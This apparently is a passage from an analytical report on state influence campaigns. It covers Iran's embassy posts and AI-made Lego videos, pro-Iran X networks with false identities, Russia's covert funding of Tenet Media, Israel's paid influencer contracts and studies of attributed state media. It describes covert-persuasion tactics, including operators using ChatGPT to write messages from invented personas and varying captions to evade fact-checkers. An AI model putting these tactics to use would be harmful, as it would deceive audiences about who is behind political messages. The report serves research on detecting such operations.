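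Jessica Brandt, the former head of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks the American government has no good tool for this kind of campaign. She argues in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* that officials built sanctions, public exposure and disruptive cyber operations to deal with covert campaigns, and should not use them against satire that a government publishes openly. Labels and deepfake detectors don't help much either, because viewers don't mistake the videos for real footage. Her view is close to the claim under test, but she doesn't conclude that platforms should remove the embassies' posts. She recommends breaking up the hidden parts of Iran's network and answering the open parts with accurate information about repression in Iran.

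### Two counts of the same campaign

Sikora and Bodnar work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation. They started from an existing list of roughly 150 accounts and compared the first 50 days of the war with the 50 days before it. They left out accounts associated with Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei because he was killed at the start of the war. ASL19 counted only embassy and consulate accounts, over 72 days.

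| | ISD | ASL19 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | About 150, of missions and officials | 98, of missions only |
| Dates in 2026 | 28 February to 18 April | 28 February to 10 May |
| Posts | About 40,000 | More than 42,600 |
| Views | 896 million | More than 597 million |
| Reactions | 22 million likes, 76 million shares, 870,000 comments | 23.2 million of all kinds, including clicks |
| Average views per post | About 22,400 | About 14,000 |

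ISD's total is higher, even though it covers a shorter period, because its list includes politicians with large audiences, such as Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf. ISD's 50 days fall entirely within ASL19's 72, so the missions on ASL19's list can't have drawn more than about 597 million views in the shorter period. If both groups' software counts views the same way, the other accounts on ISD's list, including the politicians, must then have drawn at least about 299 million, a third of ISD's total. The two totals overlap heavily, so adding them would count most of the embassies' views twice.

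ISD found that posts nearly quadrupled, views rose from 55 million to 896 million, and likes from 660,000 to 22 million, about 33-fold. ASL19 found that reactions to the missions' posts rose about 80-fold. The missions' rise was larger probably because few people followed them before the war, while Araghchi was already well known. The embassy in South Africa went from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000.

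Only two posts passed a million views in the 50 days before the war, but 200 did in the 50 days after it began. Those 200 made up half of one percent of all the posts but drew at least 22% of the views, so a typical post must have drawn far fewer than the average of 22,400.

Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations gives roughly 900 million views, 22 million likes and 76 million shares over the first fifty days. These match ISD's rounded figures for the same period, so they are not a separate third count.

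The figure of 76 million shares is almost certainly too high. It averages 1,900 shares per post, compared with 550 likes, even though the most-shared post had only 46,000 shares and the most-liked had 216,000 likes. ASL19's total of 23.2 million reactions includes reposts and covers a longer period. ISD's separate study of two pro-Iran networks on X found roughly four or five likes per repost. At that rate, the officials' 22 million likes would correspond to 5 or 6 million shares.

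Reposts may explain the error. ASL19 found that 44% of the missions' posts were reposts, often of Araghchi or the foreign ministry's spokesman. If 10,000 people share a post by Araghchi, 20 embassies among them, and the counting software gives each embassy's repost the original's share count, it adds 200,000 shares that nobody made. Such an error would inflate the total without raising the figure for the most-shared post, as in ISD's data. The pre-war figures have the same oddity, with 4.3 million shares to 660,000 likes, so the error seems to come from the method rather than the wartime surge. Nothing suggests that the view count has the same problem, but it came from the same kind of software.

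### A studio with a government customer

Explosive Media, known in Persian as Akhbar Enfejari ("Explosive News"), began in 2025 with short Persian videos of young presenters commenting on events. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, it began making AI-generated videos in English, with Lego-style figures and rap soundtracks. In one, Trump falls through a whirlwind of documents about Epstein. Embassies and state media shared the videos widely.

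The group has described its ties to the government in several ways. It first called itself totally independent. In April, a representative who goes by "Mr Explosive" told the BBC that he did not work for the government, then, after more questions, that the government was a "customer". He had told the BBC in earlier messages that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. RTÉ reported that the group said it kept its editorial independence. After the authorities began in late May to restore the internet access they had cut off at the start of the war, the group told Iranians on Telegram that it had been "waging a media war in Iran's favour", according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

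By the end of November, Explosive Media was stressing its independence again. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian report on the group's interview with CGTN, quotes a member as saying that the government doesn't run it. He said that the group earned money from selling and licensing music, and claimed that a member of the American military gave it part of his monthly pay. Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster two days after CGTN posted the interview, celebrates the studio's place on a list of influential Muslims.

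These statements can all be true, since a studio can take commissions and still decide what else to make. But viewers can't tell whether an official ordered a particular video, and the BBC didn't establish which projects officials had commissioned. If the Lego videos were among them, they are undisclosed sponsorship; otherwise, they are the work of a sympathetic private group that also has the government as a client.

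Canada's Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM Canada), a government unit that tracks foreign information operations, takes the firmer view in *Explosive Media* (2026) that the studio is likely linked to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Its evidence is that a man who appears in more than twenty of the studio's Persian videos seems to have worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign. The man also appeared on a Telegram account of Jalili's, telling its followers to find him at Explosive Media.

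That is good evidence of a personal connection to Jalili's circle, but it does not show that Jalili pays for the videos or approves them. RRM Canada dates both the Telegram appeal and the studio's launch to June 2025, but its endnotes for the appeal cite posts from December 2024 and January 2025. The BBC dates the studio's first videos to early 2025, which fits those posts better.

The group's hostility to one faction before the war doesn't rule out ties to another. *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media* sorted 2,840 posts from the group's Persian Telegram channel, dated 31 December 2025 to 9 April 2026, and found "anti-regime" commentary before the war, then a sudden turn on the night of the first strikes. One of the earlier posts mocked the appointment of an economic adviser, and another featured a man telling people to protest "within a framework". But Jalili lost the 2024 election,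 and a supporter of his could easily mock an appointment by the government that won it.

Other evidence of official support is circumstantial. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who argues that anyone in Iran with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos during the blackout must be cooperating with the government, officially or unofficially. Mr Explosive told the BBC that he was using "journalist internet" granted by the government. This shows that the authorities were willing to let the group work, but not that they directed it.

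### How many people saw the Lego videos

RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide watched the videos in March 2026. It thinks the true number was probably about 200 million, because platforms often removed the videos, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

Even the lower figure, 83 million, is uncertain, because RRM Canada also calls it "total views". If it counts views and the average viewer watched four of the videos, it represents about 21 million people. If it counts users, a person who saw one video on TikTok and another on Instagram could be counted twice. However, the estimate also seems to leave out X, where the embassies were sharing the videos. RRM Canada's chart of views by platform covers only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, with TikTok well ahead.

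According to RRM Canada, Russian and Iranian state media boosted the first Lego video within twelve hours but did little for the videos' popularity after that. Its evidence for the small later effect is that only about 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts in Russia or Iran. But a test based on location would probably miss an Iranian embassy that posts from its office in Pretoria.

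### YouTube's removal and Iran's protest

YouTube closed the group's channel under its policy on spam, deceptive practices and scams. According to AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026), a spokesman said the suspension dated from 27 March but didn't explain what the group had done wrong. About two weeks later, the group complained on X that YouTube had taken down its channel "again", for "violent content", as Combs (2026) reported on 10 April in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*. The two reports may concern different removals, since the group's founder says that YouTube and Instagram have both taken down its pages several times.

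According to The National, the policy covers misleading thumbnails, spam in comments, unauthorised use of other people's content and financial scams, among other things, and also applies to links. YouTube gave Middle East Eye a fuller statement, quoted in MacDonald (2026), *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*, but again gave no details of the breach.

The removal could be evidence about the claim in several different ways.

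- YouTube may have concluded that the group was hiding its government ties. That would be ordinary policing of deception, but YouTube didn't mention a government, and it closed the channel before Mr Explosive's admission to the BBC.
- The group may have broken a routine rule, for example by using Lego's designs without permission or by opening a new channel after a ban. In that case the removal has little to do with state persuasion. Lego had not commented publicly.
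- The group's account may be right, and YouTube may have objected to violence in the videos. That would be a rule about content, but YouTube's statement contradicts it.

In its statements to reporters, YouTube didn't use "coordinated influence operations", its usual label for networks that hide state involvement. So the case is weak evidence that YouTube detected undisclosed state sponsorship or objected to state persuasion itself, though it does show that a platform can remove a popular pro-government channel.

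Other platforms did less. According to Combs, Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it. AFP cited reports that Instagram had taken the account down, and AFP found another account active under the group's name on 15 April. Meta didn't comment. The group's accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram were still running in mid-April. AFP also found that YouTube's ban had little effect on the videos' reach because other creators kept posting copies there.

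On 13 April, Iran's foreign ministry protested YouTube's ban on the channel. The Express Tribune's *Iran criticises YouTube ban on LEGO-style war satire channel* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, who called the channel "independent" and accused YouTube of suppressing the truth about an illegal war. Baqaei did not mention that his government was the studio's customer. He posted the protest on X, which Iran has blocked for years, during a blackout that kept most Iranians offline.

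### The AI tools behind the videos

Nobody outside the group seems to know which AI tools made the Lego videos. In late March, 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) described the makers and their tools as unknown. The founder later said in an interview for *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media* that the group combined AI tools with animation software and editing, but he refused to name any of the tools. He said that some were the group's own and that it used VPNs to reach others because of sanctions.

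On 1 January, the group's Telegram channel posted instructions for making Christmas portraits with Google's Gemini and advised readers to switch on a VPN first. So its members knew how to use Gemini, but they may not have used it to make the Lego videos. The watermarked video that EBU Spotlight examined came from a different maker. Running SynthID on the Lego videos would be an obvious test, but EBU Spotlight doesn't report having done so. A positive result would connect the videos to Google's tools, but Google would still have to work out which account made them. A negative result would not rule out Google's tools, because "in-house" tools and later editing make the result harder to interpret.

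No AI developer is known to have acted against Explosive Media. It does not appear in the 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI threat reports described above, although Anthropic banned users at Iranian propaganda bodies who had also used VPNs to get access. Evading the regional block would be reason enough to ban the group too.

### Two networks on X that passed a billion views

ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) examines two groups of X accounts, which ISD named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War, during the first month of the war. ISD's analysts found the first accounts in their own "For You" feeds, where X's algorithm selects posts for each user. They found others by looking at who reposted whom, when accounts bought badges and how they named themselves.

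| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 23 | 18 |
| Views, 28 February to 27 March | More than 772 million | More than 370 million |
| Reposts that came from within the network | 82% | 91% |
| Accounts that changed username | 80% since the war began | All, in March |
| Where most accounts appeared to be | West Asia | South or Southeast Asia |

These accounts had misleading identities, though whether that makes them fake depends on the definition. Accounts apparently based in West Asia took names that made them look like news outlets from China, India or North Korea, while others called themselves "USA ARMY NEWS" or "US DEFENCE ARMY". One account, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021. Some accounts in Verified4War carried a "parody" or "commentary" label, which ISD thinks was a way around X's ban on impersonation.

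ISD did not establish who ran the accounts, or whether one person or group controlled each network. It suspects that coordinated inauthentic behaviour inflated the networks' popularity, but it can't tell from its figures which views were genuine and which were bought or automated. The accounts' locations are also uncertain, because VPNs can disguise them. The evidence therefore supports describing them as accounts with false identities that worked together, but not as "fake people".

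The evidence that a state is behind these networks is even weaker. Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, as did a Russian diplomat and state media staff from Iran and Russia. Verified4War spread Lego-style clips that had first become popular through Iranian state media. ISD found nothing else to connect either network to a government, and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause. Official accounts may have shared the posts simply because they liked them.

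RRM Canada described this finding imprecisely when it cited the study, writing that ISD put "Iran's broader AI-driven operations" at over a billion views. ISD counted the views of 41 accounts, which it did not attribute to Iran, and many of their posts involved no AI.

These networks used false identities and averaged about 41 million views a day, while the official accounts averaged about 18 million a day over a 50-day period. The real gap may be smaller than the difference between these averages, because the periods differ and the embassies' busiest days came in early April, after ISD had stopped counting the networks. Accounts with misleading names still probably drew more views on X in this war than the state's own accounts, despite being fewer than a third as many.

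So X struggled with more than openly attributed speech. It had a clear basis for acting against the networks, yet it sold badges to many of their accounts and recommended their posts. X eventually removed many of the accounts, but ISD couldn't tell whether the company knew they belonged to networks or had caught them one at a time for something else. X had also recently introduced a rule against unlabelled AI-generated footage of armed conflict, which applies whether or not the poster uses a false name. ISD found that X enforced the rule unevenly. It had labelled footage of an invented missile strike on Tel Aviv, which got more than 11 million views, but not invented footage of captured American soldiers.

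### Why views don't show persuasion

A view on X means that a post appeared on someone's screen. One person can account for many views, and the count doesn't show whether viewers watched a video to the end, understood the joke or already agreed with it. Likes are a little more informative because they show approval, but only from the people who chose to give it.

Many viewers probably needed no persuading. 404 Media cites a Pew poll from the first month of the war in which 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Mahsa Aminolahi, an Iranian journalist who contributes to EBU Spotlight, sees confirmation bias in the response, with people sharing what matches their existing opinions about America and Israel. Iran can get hundreds of millions of views from such an audience without changing anyone's mind. ISD concluded that the two networks aimed more to entertain their audience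 than to convince it.

Sikora and Bodnar also write that the embassies' posts have helped people online forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses, and they call this rebranding arguably Iran's most notable win in the war. Their data can't support that, because they measured posts and reactions, not opinions. Testing it would require asking people what they thought of Iran before and after the posts, and comparing those who had seen them with similar people who had not.

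They argue more convincingly that the war alone doesn't explain the rise in attention. All the missions represented the same country in the same war, but some did far better than others. Four of them (the embassies in South Africa, India and Zimbabwe and the consulate in Hyderabad) each got more likes in 50 days than all 150 accounts together had received in the previous 50. ASL19 found that the mission in Japan posted nearly as often as the one in South Africa, yet it is not among the four. Style and language probably helped, but comparing missions provides evidence only about reach.

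The BBC found one sign that the Lego videos influenced what people believed. American forces had rescued an airman shot down over Iran, but an Explosive Media video showed the Iranian military capturing him. Mr Explosive suggested that there may have been no rescue and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. An American TikTok influencer then told her followers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and that the mission had been about uranium. Her video is better evidence of influence than a view count because she repeated a specific claim as fact. But it doesn't show what she believed before she saw the Lego video, or how many of her followers believed her.

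## Real influencers paid or courted by states

As far as anyone knows, nobody paid the American influencer who repeated Explosive Media's claim about uranium. Other influencers have taken government money, often without their followers knowing, and some have accepted free trips. They post under their own names and from their own accounts, so searching for fake accounts turns up little. The cases below start with posts that told viewers nothing about the government involved and end with clips that a government had signed.

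### Russian money at Tenet Media

In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with secretly funding and directing a Tennessee company that published political videos. The company was Tenet Media, which the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, identifies only as "U.S. Company-1."

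Prosecutors allege that RT sent Tenet about $9.7 million between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90% of the money the company received. The money came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and the transfer notes often described it as payment for electronics, including iPhones in the note on one $318,800 transfer. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor, and Afanasyeva used two invented names to post hundreds of videos or direct their posting. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube and never told viewers about RT's involvement.

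Much of this material was ordinary American commentary on subjects such as immigration and inflation. Prosecutors acknowledge the videos did not all express the same views, but say most served RT's aim of deepening divisions in the United States. Sometimes the direction was more specific. After gunmen attacked a Moscow music venue in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked one of Tenet's founders to focus on blaming Ukraine and the United States.

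Most of RT's money seems to have gone to famous hosts. Under the contracts described in CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions*, one commentator got $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus for four weekly videos, and another got $100,000 for each weekly video. Together, the two contracts would cost more than $800,000 a month, close to the average of about $880,000 that RT was sending. The videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, so RT paid up to 61 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms.

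The Justice Department did not accuse the hosts of wrongdoing, and said that some of them had received false information about who was funding the company, according to ABC News' *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation*. The hosts, among them Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, said they hadn't known where the money came from. If that is true, a rule telling influencers to disclose their sponsors would not have helped, because the hosts could not disclose a sponsor they didn't know they had. (The two defendants were at large when the charges became public, and an indictment is only an allegation.)

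Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour is hard to apply to this case because Tenet and its hosts were real, but RT's staff ran the operation under false identities. YouTube closed Tenet's channel after the indictment, describing this as action against coordinated influence operations. Later that month, Meta banned RT and related Russian outlets from its apps worldwide, citing foreign interference. The ban fits Gleicher's 2019 reasoning that a state using deception could also lose its open pages.

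Both companies acted only after prosecutors published their evidence. The decisive clues were bank transfers and false names used inside the company, which a platform would not normally see.

### Influencer contracts on a public register

Israel's campaigns in the United States leave more of a public record. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who work to influence Americans for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute, and anyone can read the filings. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, used these filings in a 2026 paper. It found that Israel had spent more than $100 million on registered influence work since 2023 and that its newer methods included paying influencers directly.

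One such contract went to Bridges Partners, a firm that two Israeli consultants set up in Delaware in June 2025. JTA (2025), a Jewish news agency, reported that the firm received nearly $200,000 soon afterwards to recruit and coordinate American influencers for the "Esther Project". The contracts were worth up to $900,000, and each influencer was expected to post 25 to 30 times a month. The firm said its purpose was to promote "cultural interchange" between the United States and Israel.

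Bridges Partners' *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025), filed by one of its partners, lists the client as the Israeli government through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group. So the money went from the government to Havas, then to Bridges Partners, and finally to the influencers. The register covers every step except the payments to the influencers, because none of them had registered.

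Viewers could not easily find the missing information themselves. In October 2025, Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?* reported that the project had 14 to 18 influencers. The magazine searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard disclosure with the firm's name and found nothing. A text search would miss a disclosure that an influencer had worded differently or spoken aloud, but no such disclosure is known. The former Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich, a registered agent of the Republic of Srpska in Bosnia, does label his posts.

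The magazine's estimate of about $7,000 a post is doubtful. If 14 influencers each made 25 posts a month, their posts would cost $2.45 million a month at that price, nearly three times the whole budget. Either they posted much less than JTA's figure implies or they earned much less per post.

Steinberg, the partner who had registered, did not reply to the magazine. Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* reports that the Quincy Institute, which publishes the magazine, and the campaign group Public Citizen wrote to the Justice Department asking it to make the firm name its influencers. The American Conservative later reported that some consultants the firm paid belonged to a network of evangelical Christians around President Trump, though consultants do not necessarily post content themselves.

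A second firm, Show Faith by Works, planned to hire influencers but may not have done so. Israel hired the firm to reach evangelical Christians, and the firm wrote in a filing that it would look for influencers to pay "in exchange for favorable coverage". Israel's foreign ministry told Haaretz that claims about such payments were false. The firm's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026, is consistent with that denial. The firm reported spending $3.3 million, but it ticked only pamphlets and other publications as a type of distribution and left the social media box empty.

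### Brad Parscale's campaign

The largest contract went to Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, Trump's digital strategist in 2016. Ynetnews' *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises an investigation by Time magazine. Havas hired the firm in September 2025 for $1.5 million a month to produce at least 100 pieces of content monthly and to influence how AI tools such as ChatGPT describe Israel. Three people familiar with the work told Time that influencers got suggested wording in private group chats, and that their pay depended on their posts' reach and engagement.

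None of that appears in the firm's later filing. Clock Tower X (2026) reported a contract worth $4.5 million a month from April to October, a total of $31.5 million, for "Digital Advertising" in a campaign against antisemitism. It named no influencers and described its work as activities "consistent with the registration". The filing shows that Israel was paying Parscale, but not which posts the money bought. The firm filed it on 7 June, more than two months after the period it covers began.

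The campaign became a political dispute after the United States and Iran agreed a temporary ceasefire on 17 June. A senior American official noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted nearly identical criticisms of the deal, and concluded that they were coordinating. Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that an Israeli-funded campaign had tried to derail the negotiations. Parscale rejected this in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*, and told Time that he had never funded or organised any effort to undermine Trump. He added that the influencers had supported Israel long before his campaign.

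The evidence for paid, scripted posts is stronger than the evidence for an Israeli plan to sink the ceasefire. Three people described how the payments and suggested wording worked, and Parscale's quoted denials are about Trump's policies, not about paying influencers. The similar posts on the ceasefire could have come from the same group chats, or from people copying one another. Time's evidence for the plan comes largely from unnamed officials, some of whom felt the posts had damaged their own policy.

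The influencer Eyal Yakoby confirmed that he took money to combat antisemitism online, but said that nobody had ever paid him to express a view he didn't already hold. That may well be true, but a government that pays sincere supporters still gets more posts from them, at the times it wants, and perhaps in wording it has chosen. Viewers who learned of the payment could still accept that the opinion was real, but they would have reason to think differently about how often or when it was posted.

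A coordination detector might have flagged the nearly identical posts. The reviewer would then have found real Americans with known opinions, and Meta's current rule probably doesn't apply to them. TikTok's ban on paying creators for political content fits these contracts better, but to apply it, TikTok would have to know who was being paid, which the filings do not reveal. Anthropic's rule on concealed sponsors also depends on knowing this.

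### Debates filmed on campus

*Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows* (Kurunç, 2026) describes more detailed disclosures about a newer project, filed on 20 November by Bimot Digital, a Tel Aviv firm. For $250,000, the firm will train four to six English-speaking debaters, send them on a ten-day American tour and film them arguing about Israel with people they approach at random. It has promised at least 80 short videos and aims for 10 million impressions on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, with up to 12 weeks of paid promotion.

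Here the register includes at least one performer, the Israeli activist Havtam Layo, who disclosed a fee of $3,139. The filings are less clear about where the money comes from. Under the agreement, LDRS Group, an Israeli unit of the marketing company Stagwell, pays the fee, "not the Ministry", although LDRS acts on behalf of the State of Israel. None of the organisations involved has commented publicly.

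The firm will need consent from the people its debaters talk to on camera, who won't be paid. Kurunç doesn't say whether the debaters will tell these people that Israel is behind the project. If the firm labels the clips as FARA requires, the platforms' rules on deception probably wouldn't apply. Paying to promote the clips on TikTok could still break its ban on political advertising, if TikTok counts an argument about Israel as political.

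### Trips and access

Governments also offer influencers travel, interviews and access to places that other visitors can't reach. Columbia Journalism Review reports that several branches of the Israeli government, including the Diaspora Affairs Ministry, have organised delegations for content creators with American audiences. Those invited include a former Miss Israel who lives in New York and a conservative American commentator, Xaviaer DuRousseau. Israel has also approached much more famous people, including the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Stephen Curry, according to Ynetnews' *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

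The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state news outlets and local governments had organised and paid for trips by foreign YouTubers friendly to Beijing, and had shared the creators' videos with their own large followings. Creators replied that they kept control of what they said.

That reply can be honest but incomplete. A host doesn't need to supply a script, because it chooses what visitors see and whom they meet. It can also choose guests who are likely to enjoy themselves. The trip may also change a guest's mind. Lance Johnston, an influencer who visited Israel in August 2025 on a tour partly funded by the foreign ministry, told Responsible Statecraft that his views had evolved and he was now fine with sending Israel weapons. When he tells his followers this, he is giving his own opinion, which a government helped to form.

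Platform rules barely address influencers paid or courted by states. TikTok's disclosure setting for commercial content might apply to a hotel stay paid for by a city's tourist board. It applies less clearly if the influencer says during that trip that foreign reporters have lied about the region. Viewers have to rely on the influencer to mention that the stay was paid for.

### Encouragement from invented fans

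Influencers can also receive encouragement from fake personas. In one of the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, users posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer who now lives in the United States and had criticised the country, to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI called the tactic apparently novel.

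The officer had already been critical, so the operators wanted more of the same, as with Israel's paid supporters. But they offered what looked like public demand instead of money. People who make videos for a living watch for signs of what their audience wants, and may not check whether that audience is real.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the messages influenced any video. If they did, the video would express a real person's own opinion, with no payment to disclose. The messages broke OpenAI's rules, and a platform could remove the accounts that sent them under an ordinary ban on fake personas. But the video would stay online, and the platform would have no obvious reason to remove it.

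### How a signed clip loses its source

In all these cases someone hid something, even if only the cost of a flight, but reposting can separate a message from its source without anyone hiding anything. For example, a state broadcaster might publish a video on its own account, with its logo, and the platform might add a state-media label. A viewer who likes the video can share it in several ways, each of which keeps different signs of the source.

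| Trace of the source | Viewer uses the share button | Viewer downloads and re-uploads it | Viewer re-uploads a short excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the original account | Kept | Lost, unless the app stamps it on the file | Lost, unless the app stamps it on the file |
| Platform's state-media label | Usually kept | Lost | Lost |
| Disclosure in the caption | Kept | Lost, unless copied | Lost, unless copied |
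| Logo in the picture | Kept | Kept, unless cropped | Kept, unless cropped |
| Disclosure at the start or end of the video | Kept | Kept | Often lost |

People may re-upload a video instead of sharing it for ordinary reasons, such as using a different app from the one where they found it, adding a joke, or getting the views themselves. Kurunç raises the same problem with the debate clips, which can lose their FARA label as they spread.

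State content can quickly lose its attribution when people repost it, even if nobody lies about who they are. Suppose an embassy's signed video gets 200,000 views, and a hundred real people download it and post copies without the embassy's name. If each copy gets 20,000 views, the copies have 2 million views between them, and only about 9% of all views include the embassy's name.

When independent influencers repost a state's video, it isn't attribution laundering, because the state may have done nothing except make a video that people wanted to share. The state may welcome the reposts and design its videos to still work when excerpted, but so may any advertiser.

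A state that can recruit real influencers would gain little from fake accounts. A real influencer already has followers who trust or at least like her, while a new fake account has few followers and the platform may remove it. After YouTube's ban, Explosive Media's videos kept circulating in copies that other creators posted.

Some rules apply to content no matter who posts it, including X's rule on unlabelled AI footage of armed conflict and TikTok's requirement to label realistic AI-generated scenes. Neither covers a cartoon or a genuine recording of a minister's speech. Platforms already match copies of videos to enforce copyright, so they could probably apply a state-media label to exact copies too. Excerpts in someone's own commentary would be harder, because a critic who shows ten seconds of CGTN to rebut it would get the same label as an admirer.

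### Persuasion without deception

Interviews with people who make political content suggest that many would rather not deceive anyone, at least about the use of AI. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people in Taiwan and 37 in India around the 2024 national elections. In both places they spoke to what they call defenders, such as fact-checkers and journalists. They interviewed creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers, only in India.

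They sorted AI-made portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders swapped into a gloomy Bollywood scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

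Most defenders had expected deepfakes, but these were rare compared with other uses of AI. The Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade, and many made their use of AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon, because people who accept the message don't care whether the picture is real. The same reasoning could apply to Iran's Lego videos.

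Creators also had selfish reasons to be open. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, started adding a visible watermark to his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, said he would stop getting work if people in his small industry found out he was doing anything shady. These pressures do much less to restrain anonymous accounts, which can change their names and start again, than people with reputations to protect, such as established influencers.

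The division between obvious and hidden concerns only the use of AI, though, so a video can be an obvious cartoon while its sponsor stays secret. One Indian influencer said it helps to have ChatGPT write varied captions for a campaign, because fact-checkers notice when captions are too alike and tell people that the posts are sponsored. Daepp and colleagues also found that political campaigns could get around platforms' limits on spreading content by hiring influencers.

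The study is limited evidence about states. The creators it describes worked mostly on Indian domestic politics, and the researchers observed governments taking part only in Taiwan, where they interviewed no creators. Creators also have an incentive to make their trade sound honest when they describe it to a researcher. That makes the remark about captions more credible, because the influencer was admitting to a way of hiding who had paid.

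## Experiments on whether knowing the source weakens the message

If people discounted a message once they knew a government was behind it, monitors could miss a lot of openly attributed persuasion without much harm. Experiments can show whether people do this. Researchers randomly assign people to see a state's message or something unrelated, then compare the two groups' opinions to see whether the message persuades. To measure the effect of naming the source, they also have to show some people the same message without attribution. Many studies of state media leave out that group, so they can show that an openly attributed message works but not whether it would have worked better unattributed.

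### Chinese and Russian broadcasters

Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, showed people in 19 countries real material from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, describes an earlier version of the study, in which more than 6,000 participants each watched two videos. One group saw two Chinese videos, another two American ones, and a third one of each, while a comparison group watched two nature videos. In the nature group, 16% preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos.

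For every hundred people who watched the Chinese videos, about 38 more preferred the Chinese system than otherwise would have. That may make the change in each person's view sound larger than it was. In the published study, the average respondent moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, and a small shift near the middle of a scale can move many people from one side to the other.

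Many participants also knew few facts that contradicted the videos. In the nature group, 43% thought that China had a democratic political system, and 48% thought that its citizens had a right to free speech. Respondents in Africa and Latin America were more likely than others to prefer the Chinese models. Europeans and North Americans were far less likely to favour China, even after watching the videos. The American videos raised preference for the American political model by only 8 points, perhaps because most people already preferred it.

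None of the four groups watched the Chinese videos with the source hidden, so the experiment can't show how much knowing the source weakened the videos' effect.

Two studies of RT did vary what people knew about its source. Carter and Carter (2021) argue in *Questioning More* that foreign propaganda changes beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home. They found that RT content made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to give up its role as a cooperative global leader, even when they were told that the Russian government financed RT. But RT didn't change what people thought of domestic politics or of the Russian government.

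Fisher (2020), in *Demonizing the enemy*, gave Americans an RT article that criticised Ukraine's government and varied whether they knew its source. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, lists this among studies that found significant effects and cites it as evidence that audiences often correct too little for a source's bias.

These studies are evidence against the idea that naming a message's source stops it from persuading people. A viewer can distrust Russia and still think worse of Ukraine after watching the message.

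### State media that backfired on a copy of TikTok

Chinese state media has also backfired in the United States. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos from state accounts such as CGTN and the Chinese embassy in the United States, some contained videos by pro-China influencers, and the rest had only videos unrelated to China or politics. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, while the others could scroll past them as they would on TikTok. Everyone then rated China on a four-point scale.

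| Change in rating of China, compared with unrelated videos | State media | Pro-China influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who could skip videos | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| Participants who had to watch | −0.09 (not statistically significant) | +0.17 |

If everyone whose opinion changed moved by one step, then out of every hundred people who could skip videos, influencers would have won over a net 21 and state media would have put off a net nine. People who saw state media also reported more anger.

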